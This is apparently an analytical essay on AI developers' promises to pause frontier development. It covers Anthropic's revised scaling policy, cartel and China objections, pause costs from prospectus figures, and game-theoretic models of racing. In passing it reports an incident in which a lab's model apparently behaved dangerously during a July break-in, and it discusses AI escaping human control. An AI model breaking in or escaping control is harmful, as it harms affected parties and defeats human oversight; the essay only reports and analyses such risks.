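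Karnofsky replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He granted that people could easily have thought the commitment was firmer. Later versions include the warning about other developers, but the 2023 text is much harder to read that way because it explicitly rejected rivals' models as an excuse.

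Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and make the case for voluntary measures when governments were readier to regulate. If so, the company got most of the benefits of the promise early, while most of the burden of keeping it would come later. A company in that position has an incentive to make the promise and later to drop it, even if it was sincere at the start.

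Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, conceded much of this. He wrote that the company's text and its employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they were, which "reflected pretty poor judgement". He also disclosed that discussion of something like version 3 was widely accessible to staff as early as January 2025, after which Anthropic published two more versions of the old policy. Thomas denied that there was a single moment of decision, and companies discuss many ideas they never adopt. But outsiders who relied on the published text could not have known that its central promise was in doubt, and the same could happen with a promise to take part in a joint pause.

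I think Mowshowitz raised the most serious objection. The old footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards when a rival was already creating the danger and Anthropic would add little to it. The new policy lets Anthropic cross a threshold first, even when the added risk is large. Competitors "blazing ahead" cannot justify that much added risk. Anthropic itself wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while the others continue, "has not yet arisen".

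Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred that it drop the promise and explain why. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they thought the change removed little real protection. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover models used only inside the company.

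Williams and Freund worried that a report calling the risk unacceptable and then defending going ahead would alarm fewer people than a pause, which would have been a costly signal that the danger was real. They also worried that the eleven other companies that had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's might now weaken them without adding any transparency. And they thought a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei's call for legislation in November, nine months later, partly answers that criticism.

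### Promises by other developers

OpenAI made a more striking promise in its 2018 charter. If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI decides which rivals are value-aligned and how close they are, so it can keep the clause indefinitely without acting on it. In December 2026 it was still competing with every other frontier developer.

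The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, come closer to a shared promise to pause. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu. Each agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. The text makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on, which is hard to reconcile with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. However, each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody can penalize it for changing them. Zhipu's commitment may be the closest a Chinese developer has come to promising a pause, but it is no stronger than the other companies' commitments.

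The companies' own frameworks do allow exceptions based on rivals' behavior. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework warned that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework letting it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. With Anthropic's footnote, three leading developers had each reserved the right to relax their precautions in response to a careless rival, so one reckless release could loosen all three policies.

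These clauses follow the same logic as an offer to pause if others do, but they require much less proof. Anthropic's old footnote applied if a rival was merely "on track" to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Its current appendix requires "strong evidence" about every relevant competitor before Anthropic must hold back to match them. When the facts about rivals are unclear, as they usually are, rules like these favour continuing development.

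### How much the dropped promise proves

Distrust of Anthropic deepened during the autumn. Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, implying that they did not mean what they said. This is a poor test of sincerity, because a developer that wants a joint pause may still refuse to stop alone. In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision among their reasons.

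The same problem weakens the inference from the RSP. A developer in an assurance game has reason to drop a unilateral promise if it expects its rivals to race, and a developer in a prisoner's dilemma has reason to drop it whatever it expects them to do, so a dropped promise does little to show which game the developer is in. Suppose someone thinks Anthropic is equally likely to keep or break a verified joint pause, and that a company that would keep the pause had an 80% chance of dropping the 2023 clause, while a company that would break it had a 95% chance. With these invented figures, learning that Anthropic dropped the clause lowers the chance that it would keep the joint pause only from 50% to about 46%.

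Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and it promised not to use them as an excuse. By its own account, it dropped the promise because the politics, the tests and the cost of safeguards all turned out worse than it had hoped. A joint pause would bring unwelcome surprises too. Anthropic could also withdraw the appendix by the same procedure it used for the pause clause. The board approves the change in consultation with the Trust, and the company may publish the new text on the day it takes effect.

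On the other hand, Anthropic's main reason for dropping the clause would disappear if its rivals had verifiably stopped. It would need another reason to carry on, the obvious one being that racing alone had become more valuable than pausing together. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes an extended pause that significantly harms its own interests.

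## The view that developers should not agree to slow down together

Some critics oppose a joint slowdown even if every developer would keep its word. They object that an agreement would protect the leading companies from their competitors and, separately, that it would let another country, usually said to be China, take the lead in AI. A remedy for one of these problems can easily make the other worse.

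### Freezing the market

NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reported the fears of several smaller developers in September. David Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which builds open-source AI tools with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He said that whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market if the whole industry froze. He put his institute's model about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. A freeze would keep it there while both companies prepare to go public.

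Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most compute, capital and distribution. Perplexity, an AI company in San Francisco, thought people should be sceptical of any company that asks for regulation protecting its own market position. Alvaro Bedoya, a member of the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, feared that smaller companies shut out of the market would have to sell themselves to an incumbent or close.

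Smaller developers have an obvious interest in saying this, but the reasoning is sound up to a point. A company with a weaker model has to improve faster than the leader to catch up, and a freeze on everyone would prevent that. It could still compete on price, or on products built with existing models, so not every company would face Bedoya's grim choice.

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, was more concerned about who would set the rules. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that he objected to letting "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" decide how fast the technology should advance, and opposed giving them an antitrust waiver to do it. In June, after access to Anthropic's models was suddenly restricted, he had warned in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice* (Gomez, 2026) that countries depended dangerously on a few big technology companies.

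The White House accord gives some support to this worry, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards for the industry. No smaller developer signed it; the signatories were leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### The cartel argument

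The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes a harsher version of the objection. It argues that the leading companies lose money because they spend so much on training, and that none of them can cut this spending alone without being overtaken. OpenAI's revenue reached a record in the second quarter of 2026, yet its losses kept growing. If the leaders slowed down together, they could all spend less and keep their places.

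The magazine compares Amodei's proposals to two historical cases. During the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high. His plan covered only firms with at least 50 employees, and it influenced the National Recovery Administration, through which the US government let industries coordinate. The magazine likens this to Amodei's request for a narrow antitrust waiver. In the second case, railway companies lobbied to have their rates published so that no member of their cartel could secretly undercut the rest. The magazine compares this to Amodei's plan to let evaluators check whether each developer keeps its commitments.

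The railway parallel is the better of the two. A safety agreement and a cartel both need a way to detect cheating, so a developer might welcome evaluators for either purpose. Anthropic's early commitment to admit evaluators is evidence that it wants a joint slowdown to work, but it reveals little about Anthropic's motive. The Swope parallel is weaker because firms exempt from a cartel can undercut it, so exempting small developers would be a poor way to crush them.

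The argument has also reached the courts, where four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged deal to slow down.

### Who would accept a freeze

If these critics are right, a pause would do the leaders little harm and might even profit them, so leaders can be expected to accept one readily and followers to refuse. Sceptics of the companies' promises expect nearly the opposite, because they think the leaders will back out once pausing starts to hurt them. Self-interest could lead developers to accept a pause as well as principle could, and perhaps more reliably. But the agreement could still fail if followers refuse. Anthropic's June offer required the other developers "at or near" the frontier to stop as well, and a developer six months behind might count as near.

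The companies' public positions fit this prediction fairly well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed pacing, while Cohere, Perplexity and a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models warned against a freeze. The reported call to Trump opposing a self-regulatory body also fits, but Musk's later endorsement of pacing does not.

The same pattern has other explanations. The leading companies have the most capable models, so they are likely to see dangerous behaviour first, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face break-in in July. They may also fear lawsuits. Reporter.gr's *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ* reports that Sacks told the companies to stop presenting their interest in a slowdown as entirely selfless, and pointed out that they could be legally liable if their products caused a serious cyberattack. A company worried about liability has some reason to slow down even without an agreement.

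The leaders' actions fit the cartel argument less well. Anthropic delayed its next model alone, but a cartel member gains from holding back only if its rivals do too. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases show that the September endorsements did not produce a general slowdown, but they don't refute the cartel argument, since cartel members are also tempted to cheat.

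Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* notes that AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's essay. Investors evidently did not expect a slowdown to enrich the industry as a whole. But this is weak evidence about whether Anthropic and OpenAI would profit, because neither had listed its shares yet, and a slowdown that saved them money would reduce their suppliers' revenue.

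The prediction also assumes that a leader mainly wants to keep its current lead. A leader that expects to win outright has less reason to want a freeze, and the US government has taken roughly this attitude towards China.

### Losing the lead to China

Within two days of Amodei's essay, President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and said he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins", The Straits Times reported in *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). He then posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson also warned that emergency legislation would lose the race to China, according to TheWrap's *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart*.

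After meeting President Xi Jinping in Washington in late September, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), although he believes it leads by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". By the logic of the market objection, the United States should want a freeze to preserve that lead, and China should resist one. When Trump signed the accord with the companies a few days later, he explained that there would be a winner and a loser, and probably no second place (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). A company that likewise saw little value in a lead short of victory would reject a freeze however far ahead it was.

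Trump is concerned about the economic cost of regulation as well as about China. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that he told Fox News he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". This objection would apply to a costly slowdown even if China joined it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American labs to stay at the frontier. This is a reason to keep the best defensive tools, but a larger lead over China would not have prevented the July incident, which began inside an American lab.

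### The Chinese response

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party's People's Daily, objected to a different part of Amodei's plan and called his essay a "Cold War playbook". Its editorial accused him of wanting to strangle China's AI development and negotiate a slowdown only after the gap had widened, according to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU. de usar un "manual* (2026). The editorial cited his proposals to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect model weights from theft, and stop distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

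This criticism is hostile but has some basis, since Amodei wrote that such measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", which he considered the most important period for AI in geopolitics. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests, slammed as 'hostile'* (2026) quotes the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who saw much the same contradiction in the plan as Sinha did. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from China's fast-improving open-source models. The American Conservative, a very different publication, suspects him of much the same motive.

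The editorial argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI. That argument leaves some room for an agreement on better terms.

### A negotiated freeze, and what Trump and Xi discussed

Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, wants the United States and China to negotiate a freeze. Both countries would stop training and releasing new models until they could ensure that the leading systems could not escape human control. This goes much further than Amodei's pacing. Rice still thinks America should aim to win the race, "provided that the race can be won safely".

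The two governments have agreed to far less. In September they decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

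None of these statements limits how fast either country develops AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military understanding, and Bessent insisted that it had nothing to do with the competition. Still, Trump said in September that he was the only guardrail AI needed, and he has since discussed shared guardrails with Xi. That change makes a narrow agreement on AI more plausible, though it would fall far short of Rice's freeze.

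### The replies

Amodei's main reply to the China objection is that slowing AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He was describing an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent. This is a good reply if China observes the same limit, because the American lead need not shrink.

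The case for slowing down together is weaker if China cheats or refuses to join. Amodei fears recursive self-improvement because it could be so powerful, but for the same reason a country that pursued it in secret might gain a great deal. He seems aware of the problem, since he wrote that any agreement with China must have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that a violation would not be "militarily existential". A speed limit would have to meet one of those conditions. Without China, the United States could slow down only for as long as its lead lasted. Amodei says that lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If Trump's larger estimate is right, the country has more room to slow down.

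Export controls on chips are also a response to the China objection, because they lengthen the US lead. In his November essay Amodei backed three bills on such controls, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Washington has thus adopted the part of Amodei's plan that China resents most, but not the slowdown that the longer lead was supposed to make possible. The controls do nothing for smaller developers, and they strengthen the suspicion that Anthropic wants to be rid of its cheaper Chinese rivals.

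The best answer to the market objection is to bind only the largest developers. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successors. If the law used the same trigger as Anthropic's own 14-day wait, a developer six months behind would not have to wait and could narrow the gap while the leaders waited.

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, thinks such rules would still favour incumbents, because companies with large legal teams would end up writing them. His worry about how the rules get written is fair. A follower that reached the frontier would also face costs that the leaders had already learned to manage. But it would have caught up by then, which a freeze on everyone would have prevented.

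A rule that lets trailing developers at home catch up also lets those abroad catch up, unless they are bound too. Rice's freeze has the opposite problem, because it would stop China from overtaking the United States but also keep weaker developers in both countries from catching up.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether pacing AI development would do more good than harm. If it became necessary, they would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest automated research into safety work, or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. They want to avoid putting cautious labs and countries at a disadvantage or concentrating power in a few companies, and they would extend the American lead over China to gain time. Their plan would leave smaller developers more room to compete than a freeze would, but it would also give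 China another reason to think that the United States wants to get further ahead before it negotiates.

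## What a pause or a shutdown would cost a developer

Whether a developer keeps a promise to pause will depend partly on how much the pause would hurt it. The company would lose sales, keep paying for compute it had already ordered, and probably disappoint its investors. Some staff might leave, and rivals might overtake it. But it might also avoid a disaster or a lawsuit, and it could sell customers some of the compute no longer used for training.

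The cost depends heavily on what the developer stops. If it halts training, its current models stay on sale, and it loses money only later, when its next model is late. If it halts releases, it loses money sooner, because it has already paid to train a model that it can't sell, though it can still use that model internally to build the next one. If it shuts down a model, it loses that model's revenue immediately. Anthropic told investors that it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

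### Sales and compute contracts

The best public figures come from the documents Anthropic filed before listing its shares in November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company's revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second. The company made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second.

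These sales depend on new models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter. After a six-month halt to releases, the company would have no such models. Many customers would keep using the newest Claude if nothing better came along, so Anthropic would lose less than 80% of its revenue. But if rivals kept releasing models, customers could leave easily, because about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by usage, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

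The compute bill is much less flexible. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It owes $69.8 billion of this within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to about $269 billion, and it owes most of that regardless of how much compute it uses. Its contracts with SpaceXAI are easier to leave, since either side can cancel with 90 days' notice once an initial period ends in early 2027. They will cost about $3.1 billion a month from December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Cancelling them would save little during a six-month pause that began in January, and Anthropic would lack that compute when it wanted to resume.

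Anthropic's costs are fixed and its sales are variable, so slower growth could strain its liquidity and make a default more likely. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* highlights this risk from the prospectus. A six-month pause seems unlikely to cause either problem, though. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing added about $79 billion, which together would cover the next year's commitments three times. Anthropic could now afford to pause, although it has dropped its 2023 promise to do so.

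OpenAI has less room to absorb the cost of a pause. It spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $40 billion. But its planned spending has grown too. In February it told investors to expect a compute bill of about $600 billion, and by July the figure was $856 billion, with a projected cash burn of $278 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). OpenAI has to keep raising money to carry out this plan, so a pause that frightened investors could hurt it well before it ran out of customers.

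### Investors, staff and rivals

Anthropic's shares rose more than 34% on their first day of trading, which valued the company at around $2 trillion. At that price, a 1% fall costs shareholders $20 billion, more than Anthropic earns in a quarter. A drop in the share price could therefore easily be the largest cost of a pause, and it is also the hardest to predict.

Martin thought the fall in AI stocks after Amodei's September essay gave developers a strong incentive not to slow down, even if they sincerely wanted to. Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus that it had delayed pre-training a new frontier model by more than a month to protect it against theft. It warned that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. But investors still paid $83 a share, above Anthropic's proposed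 range of $70 to $78. They evidently tolerate a short delay for security reasons, but this is weak evidence of how they would react to six months without any frontier training.

Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the ordinary vote, so other shareholders can't order the company to end a pause. The share price still matters to those deciding whether to pause. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days after the listing before selling most of their shares, and the founders up to a year. If Anthropic paused in January, the price would fall before many employees could sell.

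On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, in remarks quoted by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He argued that the listing strengthened the company's resolve by strengthening its finances. It did strengthen the finances, but the main lessons of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, are that Anthropic won't pace development unless the whole industry does, and that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement. Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. A pause in automated AI research would therefore interrupt the plan on which it sold its shares.

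Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought Amodei's concern was genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. OpenAI did delay, and Altman cited safety concerns in calling a listing this year "ill-advised", although Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI also wanted to see how the market received its competitors. By waiting, OpenAI avoids the pressure of a daily share price, but it still has to satisfy private investors.

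A developer could lose staff whether or not it pauses. Karpf notes that competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay, and some researchers who want to train frontier models would accept it if their employer stopped. A joint pause would give them much less reason to leave, because competitors wouldn't be training frontier models either. A developer that refuses to pause may also lose people, as Anthropic lost Joe Benton. Nobody has published an estimate of either effect.

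A developer that paused alone could also lose customers to cheaper competitors. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Moonshot already sells its best open model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. If Anthropic paused for six months, customers might have an alternative to Claude that was both cheaper and better. If every American company paused and Moonshot didn't, they would all face the same problem.

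### What the freed compute is worth

OpenAI and Anthropic both believe they could sell more with more compute. According to ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that the company's revenue had closely tracked its available compute since 2023, and that more compute would have brought faster adoption and more sales. Anthropic stated in its prospectus that demand for compute had historically exceeded its capacity. A pause in training could therefore free compute to meet customer demand.

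A training pause would free a large amount of compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, collects published figures on how developers divide their compute, including Epoch AI's estimates of company spending. OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, while Anthropic spent about 60% in 2025. Anthropic's own accounts show that serving paying customers took at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users, so a training pause would free only part of that remainder.

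In that half-year, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure and earned $16.3 billion. If 27% of that spending, or about $2.4 billion, went to serving paying customers, each of those dollars brought in nearly $7. This average probably makes a training pause look cheaper than it would be, because it overstates what compute moved from training to customers would earn. The most eager customers buy first, and Anthropic warned that hardware leased for one purpose may suit another poorly.

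Anthropic's choices also suggest that it values research highly. It could have moved compute to its waiting customers at any time, but it mostly kept the compute for other uses, probably because it expects future models to earn even more. If so, it would expect a pause to cost more than the sales lost in the first year.

A pause would also affect prices. Gan cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language-model tokens, the units of text that developers charge for, is just above one. At that elasticity, a 10% price cut raises sales by slightly more than 10%, so revenue hardly changes. If that is true of the whole market, a developer that pauses alone can sell its spare compute at close to the going price, but when all developers pause and sell theirs, prices fall and most of the gain goes to customers.

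### Gan's model of the price of restraint

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a single lab that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. If their shares are *x*, *s* and *i*, then

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1,

so any extra compute for safety must come from one of the other two. Capabilities advance at the speed

φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^ε,

where *K* is the lab's total compute, *F* is the capability it has reached, and φ(*F*) is the help that its models give to research. In the main scenario ε is one half, so halving the research compute slows progress by about 29%.

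The lab starts by spending 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, it takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses the top human experts. If it halves the share spent on capability research throughout, it gets there only 4.1 months later.

Under the same equations, a lab that did no capability research for the first six months, but kept adding compute, would finish about 2.4 months late. If it instead stopped for six months from month 12, it would finish about 4.4 months late. In both cases the delay is shorter than the pause because the lab resumes with more compute, which it gets through the same contracts that make a pause so expensive.

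Gan then compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research, for a regulator who tries to minimise the chance of losing control of AI while limiting how much service customers give up. In the main comparison, moving one percentage point of compute from customers to safety lowers an index of customer service by 0.39 units. Moving it from capability research lowers the index by 0.66 units if customers can use the compute that becomes free once the research is finished, because slower research makes them wait longer for it. If they can't use it, the index falls by 0.37 units. Slower research also gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, so a point taken from research reduces the danger by 25% more than a point taken from customers.

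The answer changes when research takes a very large share of compute, because each further percentage point then speeds research up less. In Gan's model, once that share passes about 64%, a developer loses less by slowing capability research to fund safety than by funding it another way, whatever customers can use afterwards. Anthropic's accounts for early 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the share spent on research could be below 64%. Still, by Gan's model, a company that puts as much into research as Anthropic may lose less by slowing down than its revenue growth implies. Anthropic gave safety only 6% of its AI research compute in a sample week in July, so even a modest transfer would increase safety work considerably.

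However, Gan's index measures what customers lose and leaves out revenue, so it does not measure what a developer would lose. The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model accounts for rivals only through a rule that no capability may arrive more than 12 months late. That limit is generous if, as Amodei says, the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The model is therefore more useful for estimating the losses from a slowdown that everyone joins than from one that a developer attempts alone.

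### A six-month pause and a six-month shutdown

A rough calculation for Anthropic shows how the costs of a pause and a shutdown differ. It starts from the third quarter's revenue of $16.96 billion and assumes that revenue would otherwise grow by 20% a quarter, less than half the latest rate. Anthropic pays for all its compute during either a pause or a shutdown, so lost revenue is a fair approximation of lost income. The calculation covers the six months of the pause or shutdown and the six months after it. It excludes any effect on the share price and any loss of staff. The growth rates and customer responses are assumptions, not forecasts.

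Suppose Anthropic alone stops training and releases nothing new, and its revenue stays flat for six months before growth returns to 20% a quarter. It loses about $11 billion in revenue during the pause and another $20 billion in the following six months, because growth resumes from a lower level. If all developers pause, suppose Anthropic's revenue still grows by 10% a quarter during the pause, since businesses are still adopting existing models. Its total loss over the year is then about $16 billion instead of $31 billion.

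Now suppose the pause frees a tenth of Anthropic's compute for paying customers, who previously used 27% of it. If Anthropic pauses alone and sells the extra capacity at its current average revenue, it recovers about $13 billion. If everyone pauses, a demand elasticity of 1.1 implies that the extra capacity raises revenue by only about 3%, or $1 billion. Including this recovered revenue nearly eliminates the difference in cost between pausing alone and pausing together.

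That result depends on customers staying. If Anthropic pauses alone and rivals' new models cause its revenue to fall by 20% each quarter, it loses about $56 billion over the year and probably finds few buyers for its spare compute. On these figures, the main financial benefit of a joint pause is that it keeps customers from leaving for a rival that hasn't paused.

For the shutdown, suppose Anthropic withdraws a model that earns half the company's revenue but continues to develop new ones. If Anthropic acts alone, all of the model's customers go to rivals, and half of the model's revenue returns when the model does. If every developer withdraws its comparable models, half of the model's revenue moves to Anthropic's weaker models during the shutdown, and all of it returns afterwards.

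| Six-month measure | Anthropic acts alone | All developers act together |
|---|---|---|
| Training pause, before selling freed compute | $31 billion | $16 billion |
| Training pause, after selling freed compute | $18 billion | $15 billion |
| Training pause, if customers leave for rivals | $56 billion | Does not apply |
| Shutdown of a model earning half of revenue | $39 billion | $11 billion |

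A joint shutdown costs less than a joint training pause because development continues and the customers come back. If about a seventh of the revenue did not return, the shutdown would cost more. That could easily happen, since a developer would be most likely to withdraw a model after it had done something alarming. A shutdown also costs more at the start. If Anthropic acted alone, it would lose $22 billion in the first six months of a shutdown, about twice what it would lose in the first six months of a training pause.

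The cost of the same shutdown at OpenAI would depend heavily on its compute contracts. At August's rate, a product earning half of OpenAI's revenue would bring in about $10 billion in six months. Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that, on an adjusted basis, OpenAI kept 33% of its 2025 revenue after the cost of running its models. If that margin still held and the running costs stopped with the sales, the shutdown would cost about $3.3 billion. If OpenAI had to pay for the compute anyway and couldn't use it elsewhere, it would lose the full $10 billion.

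### Disasters and lawsuits avoided

Anthropic has acknowledged that people could sue it over harm its models cause, and the Federal Trade Commission formally demanded information about the safety and security of its products in October. No one has published an estimate of what these risks might cost. A pause would not remove them if existing models stayed on sale, but shutting down a dangerous model would at least stop it from causing new harm.

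A disaster could cost a developer far more than a pause or shutdown, and other AI companies might suffer too. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

If a disaster would wipe out Anthropic's entire $2 trillion value, a $31 billion training pause by Anthropic alone would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of that disaster by about 1.5 percentage points. A $16 billion joint pause would need to reduce it by only 0.8 points, and would probably reduce it more than a lone pause, because it would also restrain other companies that might cause the disaster.

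## When the shared danger is enough to stop a race

Those break-even points assume that a pause makes a disaster less likely, which depends largely on what rivals do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), took this exchange as its starting point. Five weeks later, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same economists, asked how great the danger has to be before two firms that care only about profit slow down without a government making them.

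### Two firms and a safety threshold

In the second model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). It can change its speed at any time, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. Nobody is in danger while the more capable firm's capability is at or below the threshold.

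Once that firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment. The hazard, λ, is the rate at which the firms should expect one, given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 0.15 a year means a 14% chance of disaster within a year. The hazard may rise as the leading firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, firm 1 earns profit at the rate

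exp(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂),

where *A*₁ is its own capability and *A*₂ is its rival's. The number α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how much the rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate *r*, which has to be larger than α − β, because otherwise the profits from racing forever could add up to an infinite sum.

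Suppose the firms are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If both advance at speed *g*, they stay safe and their profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β). A stream of profit that grows at a rate *k* is worth 1/(*r* − *k*) for each dollar of current annual profit, so pacing is worth

*P* = 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).

If both race instead, profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but each year's profit arrives only if no disaster has come first. With a constant hazard, this has the same effect as a higher discount rate, and racing is worth

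*R* = 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger than racing's. The discount rate cancels, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

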